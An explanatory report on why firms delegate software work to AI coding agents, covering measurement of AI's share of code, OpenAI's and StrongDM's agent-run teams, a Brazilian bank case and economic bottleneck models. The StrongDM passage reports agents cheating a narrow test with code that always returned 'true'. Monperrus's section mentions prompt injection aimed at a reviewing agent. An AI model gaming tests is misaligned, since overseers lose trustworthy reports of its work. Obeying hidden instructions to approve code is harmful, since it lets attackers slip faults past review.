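# Why firms hand most or all of their software development to AI, and when they do not

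## How software changes get made, and how much of the work AI now does

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base (all the files that make up a program), edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with limited supervision. Such agents came into wide use in 2025. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Developers vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. Some firms practise delegation, which means giving an AI system a task to carry out, while in others a person still does the task and the AI only makes suggestions. Writing code is one stage in a longer process, so whether delegation is worthwhile also depends on the other stages.

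### One change from start to finish

Suppose a company that sells to other businesses wants its customer form to record a tax number. Somebody, perhaps in the accounts department, requests the change, and the request goes into an issue tracker, the list where a software team keeps its outstanding tasks. The next step is specification, which means deciding exactly what the software should do. Even for one new field, somebody has to choose whether it is compulsory, which countries' formats to accept, and what to do about existing customers who never gave a number. The accounts department may not have considered whether a compulsory field should lock those customers out until they fill it in.

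The developer then writes the code, adding a box to the page, a column to the database and a check that rejects malformed numbers. The developer also writes tests, small programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Most teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores the history of every file. The developer works on a branch, a separate copy of the code that doesn't affect anyone else's work, and saves related edits together as a commit with a short description. Anyone on the team can later reverse a commit.

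When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base. A person or a machine then examines the change, a step called code review. A reviewer might notice that the new check refuses numbers typed with spaces, or that the new column also turns up in a data export that goes to an outside marketing firm. The developer fixes the problem, the reviewer approves, and someone merges the change, or accepts it into the code base. Customers get the field only with the next release, the version of the software that reaches users. A website may put out several releases a day, while the software in a medical device may get one or two a year.

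Upkeep is the longest stage. A country changes its number format, a library (ready-made code that the check relies on) needs a security fix, or a customer in Lisbon complains that the form rejects a valid number. The Lisbon fault is an escaped defect, meaning one that was missed before release and reached users. If the developer took a shortcut, such as copying the check into three places, every later change takes longer and carries more risk. Programmers call this technical debt. After ten years, with the developer gone and little documentation, the form may have become legacy code, meaning old code that is still in use and hard to change safely. Each repair goes through the same stages as the original request.

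### Three generations of tool

Since 2022, AI tools have entered this process at later and later stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the history in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code and handle their pull requests. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022 as an autocomplete tool that suggests the next lines while a person types. If a developer types a name for the tax-number check and a one-line comment, Copilot suggests the code for the check, which the developer can accept, edit or ignore.

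Agents that work beside a developer began to spread in early 2025. The developer types an instruction, such as "add a tax number to the customer form". The agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests, and uses any errors to try again. The developer watches, approves or rejects the edits, and stays responsible for adding the approved ones to the code base. Cursor and Claude Code are well-known examples.

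In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works alone, so nobody needs to look at the code before review. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a virtual machine in the cloud, where it writes the code, runs the tests and adds its commits to a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification when it finishes.

Demirer and colleagues map the tools onto the stages roughly as follows.

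| Stage | Autocomplete | Agent beside a developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Suggests the next lines | Writes and edits files while the developer watches | Writes and edits files unattended |
| Commit | No part | Helps, for instance by documenting the change | Makes the commits |
| Pull request | No part | Helps, for instance by summarising the change for reviewers | Opens the pull request |
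| Release | No part | No part | No part |

AI tools can help developers in two ways. Autocomplete augments the developer, who still produces everything but gets more done in each hour. An agent partly automates a stage of the work by producing output that a person must review before it is of any use. Agents can be loosely divided into two kinds by the size of the task and how closely the developer watches, but Claude Code and Codex can work either way.

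The table leaves out two stages, specification and code review. In specification, AI can propose designs, but a person has to choose among them. In code review, separate AI tools now comment on pull requests, but companies seldom rely on them alone. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in the August 2026 edition of its *AI Engineering Trends* that the median company merged 0.7% of its pull requests with AI as the only reviewer.

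### What a "share of code written by AI" counts

The phrase has no fixed meaning, and one change can yield almost any percentage. Suppose the tax-number change adds 200 lines of code in five functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. An agent working beside the developer writes 160 lines, and the developer types the other 40, which make up two of the functions. The developer saves the work in two commits, one of which names the agent as co-author, and opens the pull request personally.

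AI wrote 80% of the lines in the change and 60% of the functions, and made 50% of the commits. Its share of pull requests is 0% if only those opened by an agent count, and 100% if those with an agent as co-author count. If autocomplete also finished some of the developer's 40 lines, a survey question about code made "at least in part" with AI would cover more than 80% of the lines.

Each unit also has its own detection problem. A firm needs logs from its AI tools to count lines, and a developer may accept 160 suggested lines but delete half of them before the merge. Researchers counting functions in public code have to guess the author from the style. Commits and pull requests are only sometimes labeled. Amplifying, which runs an index of coding agents' public work on GitHub, can count the output of GitHub's own agent exactly because that agent acts through its own account. For Claude Code,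 Cursor and most others, it relies on the agent declaring its part, so it treats those counts as minimums.

### The current figures

In the oldest and most careful of the published measurements, *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) estimated that AI generated about 29% of new functions in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, in the United States. The share was 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. To detect AI-written code without relying on labels, they took functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI models existed, had one language model describe each function in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Given one function of each kind, it picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time. They ran the classifier on 5 million functions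 from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

*Science* published the paper in January 2026, and the paper's summary gives the 29% as the current level. But the data stop at the end of 2024, before either kind of agent was widely used, so the figure describes the period of autocomplete and chatbots. It also leaves out companies' private code, though Daniotti et al. note that it is close to the rates Microsoft and Amazon had claimed for their own coding.

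Jellyfish sees private code because its customers connect their systems to its software. In February 2026 it reported that 64% of the roughly 700 companies in its data generated most of their code with AI, based on the share of lines added in merged pull requests that were AI-assisted. The method relied on AI-assisted coding activity alone. A month later Jellyfish changed it to also account for how much AI output developers had accepted, and the headline figure fell to 27%.

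In April Jellyfish also changed the label, presenting the 27% as the "median AI code ratio", the AI-assisted share of merged lines at the company in the middle of the ranking. That is a different quantity from a percentage of companies, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from stricter counting. In July Jellyfish put the ratio at 28% across more than 1,000 companies. At least half of the companies were therefore at 28% or lower. By Jellyfish's revised measure, then, no more than half could have been producing most of their code with AI, which contradicts the earlier 64%.

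LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, asked engineers how much of their organisation's new code AI tools had helped to create. In its report, *Why AI isn't writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), 52% of those who could answer put the share at a quarter or less, and only 4% put it above three-quarters. The usual summary says "most teams", but the 52% is a bare majority of only those who felt able to guess. Among companies with fewer than ten engineers, 45% put the share above half. LeadDev gives the sample as 400 engineers, while *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), from Harness, the software vendor that partnered on the survey, gives it as 500 engineering leaders.

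Developers and companies report larger shares when they describe their own work. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers attributed on average about 47% of the previous month's code to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help, and 27% to themselves with no AI. These shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints; scaled to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, also found a 42% share in its survey of more than 1,100 developers, but its figure covers all committed code that AI had generated or significantly assisted. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its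 New Code* (2026).

AI's share of the work has grown fastest in counts of pull requests. According to GitHub's annual figures, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when the number of pull requests reached 110 million. Many of these are for hobby projects, and a pull request that an agent starts may never be merged.

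### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from their dates. When a share more than doubles between March and September, a spring survey is soon out of date, and a measurement from 2024 reflects a different technology. The estimates also cover different projects. AI World (2026), a website that publishes data on AI, found that 10% of pull requests in a million open-source repositories (a repository holds one project's code) listed an agent as co-author in May. That is below GitHub's 17% for March, but it covers a narrower set of projects and misses pull requests in which an agent left no label.

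The JetBrains and Jellyfish figures differ widely for other reasons. JetBrains averages over individuals, and its heaviest users pull the average up: about 31% of developers fall into a group for whom agents write 84% of the code on average, while 23% still write most of theirs by hand. Jellyfish reports the median company, a figure that a few enthusiasts can hardly change. JetBrains also relies on developers' memory of what they produced, while Jellyfish uses records of what their companies merged.

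LeadDev's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Its question was the broadest, since it counted any AI help, so its figure should have been high. It was probably lower than expected because respondents were estimating for a whole organisation, which few people can observe. The gap between LeadDev's smallest firms and the rest also suggests that larger employers lower the total. The averages are far from the most extreme cases. At one company, about 90% of pull requests became AI-authored, and one team wrote no code by hand.

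These figures are all shares of code, which is only part of the work. They exclude the decision about customers who signed up without a tax number and the hour a reviewer spent on the data export. A firm considering delegation has six questions to answer, and it can't settle any of them from its AI share of code.

- Does faster coding lead to more software that customers can use, or do changes pile up at review or wait for the next release?
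- Who checks what the agents produce, how long does that take, and which changes, if any, can go through without a person?
- What does the AI cost? Vendors measure and bill its use in tokens, units of text often shorter than a word, and the bill has to be set against the engineers' time.
- How good is the code after the merge? That covers escaped defects and security holes, and also whether the team can still change the form in five years.
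- If the form leaks customers' tax numbers, who is liable: the firm, the engineer who approved the change, or the AI vendor?
- What must the organisation change first? Agents need a harness, the tests, rules, tools and documents that let them work reliably, and somebody has to build it while people's jobs shift around it.

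## The case for handing nearly all software work to AI

Some engineers would hand agents almost every stage of a change like the tax-number field, including code review, and leave people to decide only what to build and how to tell whether it works. They argue that a firm that wants more code can run more agents, day and night, but can't do the same with the people who know what its customers need. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, said in an April 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, that with enough computing power he can have as much coding capacity as he likes, and that the only real limit is his team's attention.

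An hour spent writing a function, or reading one that an agent wrote, is an hour not spent deciding whether the tax number should be compulsory or writing a test that would catch the fault in Lisbon. The test runs on every later change, while a careful reading protects only the change being read. People who hold this view therefore spend their time on goals, tests and rules, and treat code as disposable. When an agent's pull request isn't good enough, Lopopolo's team deletes it, works out what misled the agent, fixes that, and has an agent start again from scratch.

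### OpenAI's experiment

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how Lopopolo's team tested the idea by building a desktop application under a rule that no person would write any of the code. The repository was empty in late August 2025. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything in it, including the product, tests, documentation, release tools and the first version of the agents' own instructions. Five months later the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers directing the agents had completed roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and the rate rose as the team grew to seven. Several hundred OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it.

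Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. This is an informed guess, because no second team wrote the same product by hand. In the interview, he said the first six weeks were ten times slower than doing the work himself because the agents lacked the tools and instructions they needed. Whenever an agent failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it.

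A million lines in about 105 working days is more than 9,000 lines a day, far more than three or even seven people could read carefully. The team made human review optional, and most of the remaining human review now happens after the merge. Lopopolo compares his role to that of a technical lead over 500 engineers, who reads only a sample of the code to learn where people are struggling.

### How the harness works

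Suppose this team's application needs the tax-number field. An engineer describes the task in a short prompt. The agent first reads a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents, with pointers to design decisions, product specifications, current plans and a list of known technical debt. The team keeps all of these documents in the repository with the code because the agent has no access to decisions engineers reach in a chat thread. The team had begun with one long instruction manual, but it took up space in the agent's limited working memory, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. Now programs check that the documents are current and link to one another, and an agent that runs regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

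The agent then writes the code inside a fixed structure. Each business area has the same six layers, from basic data definitions to the screens users see, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Linters, programs that scan code for broken rules, reject code that breaks these dependency rules. The team writes the linters' error messages to tell the agent how to fix each violation. Companies usually put off architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo thinks agents need it from the start because they copy whatever patterns they find.

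The agent checks each change by starting a separate copy of the application, clicking through the screens, taking screenshots, and reading the logs and performance measurements. This lets it test for itself whether it has met an instruction such as "start up in under 800 milliseconds". Given a bug report, it can record a video of the failure, write a fix, and record the fixed version. Single runs often last more than six hours, and many happen overnight.

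Agents then do nearly all of the code review. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until they approve it. At first this loop sometimes did not end, because the agent writing the code acted on every comment. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging and leave out minor points, and allowed the writing agent to disagree or postpone. Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often merges the change and deals with the test afterwards, reasoning that with this much output, fixing mistakes later is less of a burden than making changes wait. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible on a team with low output.

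People still choose the tasks, turn users' complaints into conditions that a change must meet, and approve a basic test of the application before each release.

### Cleaning up, and output since

Agents copy the existing patterns in a codebase, including the bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday, 20% of their week, removing poor code, until one day a week was no longer enough. They wrote their preferences into the repository as rules, such as using a shared helper function instead of writing a new one, and checking the shape of incoming data instead of guessing it. Agents now scan for violations on a schedule, grade each part of the code, and open small repair requests, most of which an engineer can review in under a minute. The team handles outages the same way. When a network call without a time limit sets off an alert, Lopopolo has Codex add the limit and amend the reliability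 document to require one on every future call.

The accumulated rules help new colleagues as well as agents. Lopopolo said on another podcast, Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), that each new hire made the team faster within two weeks, whereas a newcomer normally slows a team down for months.

The team's output rose further, from about 3.5 merged pull requests per engineer per day in late December 2025 to between five and ten in January, after a new model came out. Supervision then became the limit, because an engineer could follow only three to five agents at once. The team responded with Symphony, a system that gives every open task in the issue tracker its own agent and restarts any agent that stalls. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, report that merged pull requests rose by 500%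 on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. They don't say how many teams saw no such rise. They also found that problems that are ambiguous or call for experienced judgment still need an engineer working directly with the agent.

By June 2026 Lopopolo put the figure at 70 pull requests per engineer per week, or 14 per working day. OpenAI's own account gives the starting point as 3.5 a day, so the growth was about fourfold. Tessl gives it as 3.5 a week, which would make the growth twentyfold. Even the fourfold growth may overstate the gain in output, because an agent can raise the count by splitting its work into smaller pull requests.

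### What AI labs report about their own code

Other teams at the AI labs have moved the same way, though most have gone less far. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code for more than two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged across the company in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In March it asked 130 research staff to estimate how much more they produced with its best model than they would with no AI. The median answer was four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

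Such claims have been overstated before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once said that his prediction of AI writing 90% of code had come true at the company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes this, partly because the figure depends on what is counted, and notes that Amodei soon softened the claim to "many teams". More recently, Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which is far below Claude's share of the code. So agents write most of the code at Anthropic, but people still lead most of the AI R&D work.

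### Whether anyone needs to read the code

Dropping human review is the most disputed part of the position. The fullest argument for it is *The End of Code Review* (2026) by Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He first claims that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. Earlier research lists four: finding defects, enforcing a common style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. On defects, he cites studies at Microsoft which found that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors of logic and mostly comment on style and small improvements. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests, then repair the fault as well as point it out. It can also write an explanation of each change for anyone who wants one. Monperrus makes no separate argument about team awareness, and he concedes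 that teams would have to replace the informal conversations they lose, for instance by programming in pairs.

The next claim is that having agents write and people review is a dead end. Someone facing several hundred plausible lines of code can't find a subtle mistake by reading, so they approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write faster every year, while reviewers read at the same speed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) independently supports the point about speed, finding in data from 718 firms that review became a bottleneck once teams adopted agents. That bottleneck is a good reason to change how a firm reviews code, but whether it justifies dropping the human reviewer depends on what that reviewer would have caught.

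Monperrus argues that human review of routine code changes already costs more than it is worth. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their hours reviewing, and they often wait more than a day for comments on their own changes. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as ever, so at some point the cost must exceed the benefit. His claim depends on how many defects only people catch, which he does not measure. His main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a test in which they fix reported bugs in open-source projects. Fixing a known bug is a different skill from noticing an unknown one in a change that passes its tests.

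Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool is clearly useful, but it would also have missed about two-thirds of them.

Monperrus responds to five objections, some more convincingly than others. If a single agent misses faults, a firm can require several independent agents to agree, and train them to admit uncertainty. If the model that wrote the code shares blind spots with the model that reviews it, a specialised security model can do the review. Monperrus argues that reviewers never judged overall design well, so he would leave that to design documents and dedicated meetings, and he would move ethical questions to the stage where a firm decides what to build. He has no full answer to prompt injection,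 in which an attacker hides instructions in the code to make the reviewing agent approve it.

He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code that a named person must answer for. At a bank or a medical device maker, those exceptions could cover much of the important code.

### Software that was never worth building

Supporters expect agents to save some wages on work a firm already planned, but they expect a larger gain from work that would have been too expensive to approve. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so in practice no one would have started it. At OpenAI, a product manager and a designer can now request a feature without opening the code and receive a video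 of it working. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that engineers also try ideas more freely, because they lose almost nothing by throwing away a failed attempt.

Cheaper building also changes what firms buy. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the comparison that a customer faces over a given period:

- Cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in
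- Cost of building = writing + checking + moving over + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failure

Building software makes sense when it costs less than buying it, after allowing for factors that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. These can favour either option.

Suppose a firm pays $36,000 over three years for a screen recorder for 100 staff. Building one by hand might cost $40,000 for writing the code, $6,000 for checking it, $18,000 for hosting and maintenance, and $1,000 for expected failures. The total is $65,000, so the firm buys. If agents cut the cost of writing to $4,000, the total falls to $29,000 and the firm should build, provided it needs only the few functions that its staff use. But if checking, hosting and maintenance cost twice as much as expected, the total rises to $53,000 and buying is cheaper again.

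The evidence that customers are switching from buying software to building it is mixed. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Yet in the US national accounts, software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. The accounts value in-house software by developers' pay, so they wouldn't show the extra output if a team built more with the same staff. The survey doesn't show how much money the vendors lost or whether the home-made tools lasted.

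The Craft suite shows how quickly agents can produce a first version. In autumn 2026 its developers used agents to start twelve open-source alternatives to products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, and the code reached 2.6 million lines in twelve days. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical application is 50% ready for real work.

### Beyond a new product at an AI company

OpenAI achieved its result under favourable conditions. The team began with an empty repository, so it had no legacy code, and Lopopolo warns others not to expect the same result without a similar investment. Most of the product's users were colleagues, who can tolerate faults that paying customers would not. In the interview, he agreed that the product wasn't infrastructure that had to meet strict reliability targets.

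Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks points out in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She suspects that many older code bases are too irregular for a harness to be worth fitting, much as running a code checker on an old program for the first time produces an overwhelming number of warnings. She also finds no account of how the team verifies that the product does what it should. This is a little overstated, since the agents do operate the application and film their fixes, but OpenAI hasn't published how many defects reach users, so an outsider can't judge how well those checks work. Lopopolo concedes that nobody yet knows whether such a code base stays coherent over years.

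StrongDM, a security software company, has an answer to Böckeler's point about verification. Three people founded its AI team in July 2025, and the team's charter bars people from both writing code and reviewing it. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents soon learned to cheat, for example by passing a narrow test with code that always returned "true". The team therefore moved its checks outside the code base so that the agents couldn't rewrite them. Each check, called a scenario, describes something a user wants to do. A language model reviews many attempts at each scenario and estimates what fraction would satisfy the user.

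To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working copies of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs. McCarthy says engineers had long wanted such copies but never asked for them because they knew their managers would refuse.

StrongDM doesn't sell an AI model, although it promotes the tools it built this way. Willison (2026), an independent developer, saw a demonstration before the company published its account. That account gives no figures for output, defects or customers, but the team thinks an engineer should use at least $1,000 of tokens a day. The company makes security products, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that code nobody has read disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility when software fails.

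The best-documented case outside the AI industry is at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one engineer with four AI agents built a digital signature service for people without an account there, which the bank had scoped for four engineers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project delivered five features in three sprints of three weeks each, instead of the six sprints planned. Staffing cost fell from R$492,000 to R$60,000, a saving that still exceeds 85% after including the cost of the AI tools. Testers found one defect before release, and none turned up afterwards. Unlike OpenAI's product, the service had to work with the bank's existing systems and satisfy its regulators.

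The paper's claim that the project took half the usual time overstates the saving. According to the paper, the four-person team had previously delivered four or five features every four sprints, so five features would have taken it four to five sprints. Finishing in three saved between 25% and 40% of the time. The saving in labour is better supported, since one engineer worked for three sprints and the team would have needed 16 to 20 person-sprints. The reported 51% fall in effort per unit of complexity doesn't match the numbers given for it and is best ignored. The engineer under study was also one of the paper's authors, and a single project can't show whether others would have similar results.

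Agents worked alone on infrastructure and routine connections between systems, but the engineer checked each piece of code that carried business rules, and people tested every feature before release. Vilas Boas and colleagues credit the result to detailed specifications and to the engineer's four years at the bank. When a specification left out some undocumented behaviour of an old system, the agents broke that behaviour, and the repair cost more than a fuller specification would have. Vilas Boas and colleagues would now prefer two engineers and a part-time product strategist, because a project that only one person understands stops when that person leaves.

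The project also ran into a limit that better agents wouldn't have removed. The engineer's measured output per hour rose more than fivefold between the first sprint and the last, partly because the work shifted to kinds that score higher, but a piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to get through the whole process. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to scheduled acceptance testing, accessibility approvals and handovers to other teams.

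## The case that the human stages limit the gain

Economists call the kind of stage that held up the Itaú project a weak link. It is the slowest necessary stage of a process, and it limits the output of the whole. Economists argue that if coding becomes ten times faster while the same people specify, review and release software at the same pace, the firm will ship only a little more, and they use models to estimate the increase.

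### The O-ring and the sock factory

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) built a formula for work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Kremer defines a worker's skill at a task as the share of the product's full value expected to remain after the worker does the task, and multiplies the shares together.

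Suppose the tax-number change passes through five stages, and each preserves 90% of its value. The finished feature then has 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its potential value. If an agent writes the code perfectly, the figure rises to 66%, a gain of only a ninth, because the other four stages lose as much as before. In this model, several mediocre workers also cannot replace one good one.

Kremer also considers work done in sequence, where people can discard a faulty piece before anyone spends more effort on it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their part was acceptable. The most skilled people belong at the end of such a sequence, because a late mistake ruins a more valuable piece. For software, that favours putting the best engineers on review and release. But this arrangement depends on people catching mistakes between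 stages. A wrong decision to make the tax number compulsory can pass every later check of the code and spoil all the work built on it, so specification needs skilled people too.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (Jones, 2008) gives the example of a sock factory in China. Its owner needs thread, knitting machines, healthy workers, electricity, export licences and buyers, and a problem with any of them can sharply cut output. Jones treats Kremer's model as the extreme case, in which the worst task alone sets the result. He replaces it with a generalised average that has an adjustable penalty for imbalance. The ordinary average of 1 and 10 is 5.5. A moderate penalty lowers it to 1.8, a harsher one lowers it to 1.3, and the most extreme lowers it to 1, the smaller of the two numbers.

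The same reasoning explains why computers haven't raised productivity in line with their power. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as the ones people had in the 1970s, but their users aren't 100 million times as productive, because a person must still decide what to compute.

### One stage as a formula

Demirer and colleagues apply this kind of average to software, one stage at a time. At each stage, people combine what the previous stage produced with effort of their own:

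Y = (a X^r + (1 − a) H^r)^(1/r)

Y is the output of the stage, such as reviewed pull requests. X is the output of the previous stage, here the code awaiting review, and H is the human effort in this stage. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much the stage depends on X, and 1 − a is how much it depends on H. Y, X and H are multiples of their levels before the AI arrived, so X = 2 means twice as much code as before. The lower the exponent r, the more the scarcer of X and H limits Y.

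Economists usually express r as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as when a second lorry is useless without a second driver. At very high values, the two inputs are interchangeable. If only one input grows, output can keep growing with it when the elasticity is 1 or more, but reaches a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes r equal to −3.

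With an illustrative weight of 0.5 and human effort held at 1, doubling the code with AI makes X^r equal to 2^(−3), or 0.125. The bracket is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5625. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, a gain of 21%. With ten times the code, X^r is 0.001 and the gain is about 26%. With unlimited code, the first term is zero, leaving 0.5^(−1/3), which is still 1.26. The first doubling therefore produces most of the possible gain from more code.

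The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, keeping the weight at 0.5 and human effort at 1.

| Elasticity | Gain from twice the code | Gain from ten times the code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No ceiling |

A firm that has only doubled its code would struggle to tell which row it is in, because the gains range from 21% to 41%. The differences between rows become clear only with much larger increases in code.

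### Several human stages in a row

The estimate of 0.25 comes from the autocomplete tool of 2022. That tool helped only with typing code, so any benefit at later stages had to come through people's work. Demirer and colleagues took the measured 228% rise in lines of code and searched for the weight and elasticity that best reproduced the smaller rises in files, commits, pull requests, repositories and releases. The best fit gave the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75.

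With that weight, the ceiling for a single stage is 59% instead of 26%. But a release is five steps beyond a line of code, and some of the gain is lost at each step. If lines of code became unlimited, the fitted model would allow at most 59% more files, 32% more commits, 20% more pull requests, 14% more repositories and 9% more releases. The measured rise in releases after autocomplete was about 10%, so if the model is right, autocomplete had already delivered about all the gain in releases that faster typing could.

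The stage at which a tool is used can matter more than its speed. In the fitted model, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the pull requests, two steps from the end of the process, raises them by 25%.

### Where the next dollar belongs

A manager deciding where to spend more needs to know how much a little more of each input would add to output. In the example with a weight of 0.5, before any AI arrives, 1% more code and 1% more human effort each add 0.5%. After code has doubled, 1% more code adds 0.11% and 1% more effort adds 0.89%. With ten times as much code as before AI, the figures are 0.001% and 0.999%. An extra 1% of code would then be the better purchase only if it cost less than about a thousandth as much as an extra 1% of human effort.

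Once code is plentiful, a firm should spend its next dollar on the slowest human stage. If changes wait for review, the firm needs more of its reviewers' time, or tests that shorten each review. If the accounts department takes a week to decide whether the tax number is compulsory, the firm needs someone with the authority to decide it in an hour. Itaú would have done better to spend money on more frequent acceptance tests than on a fifth agent.

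The firm may already employ the people it needs. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model workers who divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the workers spend the freed time on the others and do them better. Their pay can rise because automation makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

Suppose developers used to spend half their time writing code, and agents now do all of it. The developers can then double the hours they give to the other stages, so H rises from 1 to 2, and the ceiling in the worked example doubles from 1.26 to 2.52. The 26% limit therefore depends on the assumption that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, which Demirer and colleagues make to keep the mathematics manageable. They acknowledge that developers would in practice rearrange their time. However, a firm can move those hours only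 once, and only if its coders can do the other work well.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reaches a much higher estimate with the same family of formulas. It starts from the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer at Anthropic and assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. At an elasticity of 1, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. At other elasticities, the factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91, or between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, where σ is the elasticity, attributes this to two effects that almost cancel. When the inputs are hard to substitute, researchers shift time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have become more than eight times as productive to explain the observed output.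 However, the extra code also adds less to total output.

The range from 2.75 to 2.91 corresponds to elasticities between about 0.5 and 2. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same calculation gives about 2.5, but only if an hour of coding now yields some 270 times as much code as before, which is hard to believe. Either lines of code overstate the real increase, as Anthropic suspects, or the two kinds of work are easier to substitute for each other at Anthropic than an elasticity of 0.25 implies.

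### When agents reach the later stages

A more basic objection from supporters of wide delegation is that the limit applies only while people do the later stages. At OpenAI and StrongDM, agents already test and review most of what other agents write.

Demirer and colleagues' model allows for this. At each stage, an hour of human review clears a certain amount of AI output. If agents become reliable enough for that hour to clear ten times as much, effective effort at that stage rises tenfold, as the code did, and so does output. If agents need no review at a stage, that stage no longer limits the process, and the limit comes from whichever stages people still perform.

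Agents have raised output by more than the fitted model allows for a tool that only writes code. For agents working beside a developer, the model's predictions fall about two-thirds short of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. Releases rose by 20%, about twice the model's 9% ceiling. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these agents help directly at later stages, and they expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow as AI improves. But the people who adopted agents may differ from those who adopted autocomplete in 2022, so the larger gains don't prove that the later stages have become easier.

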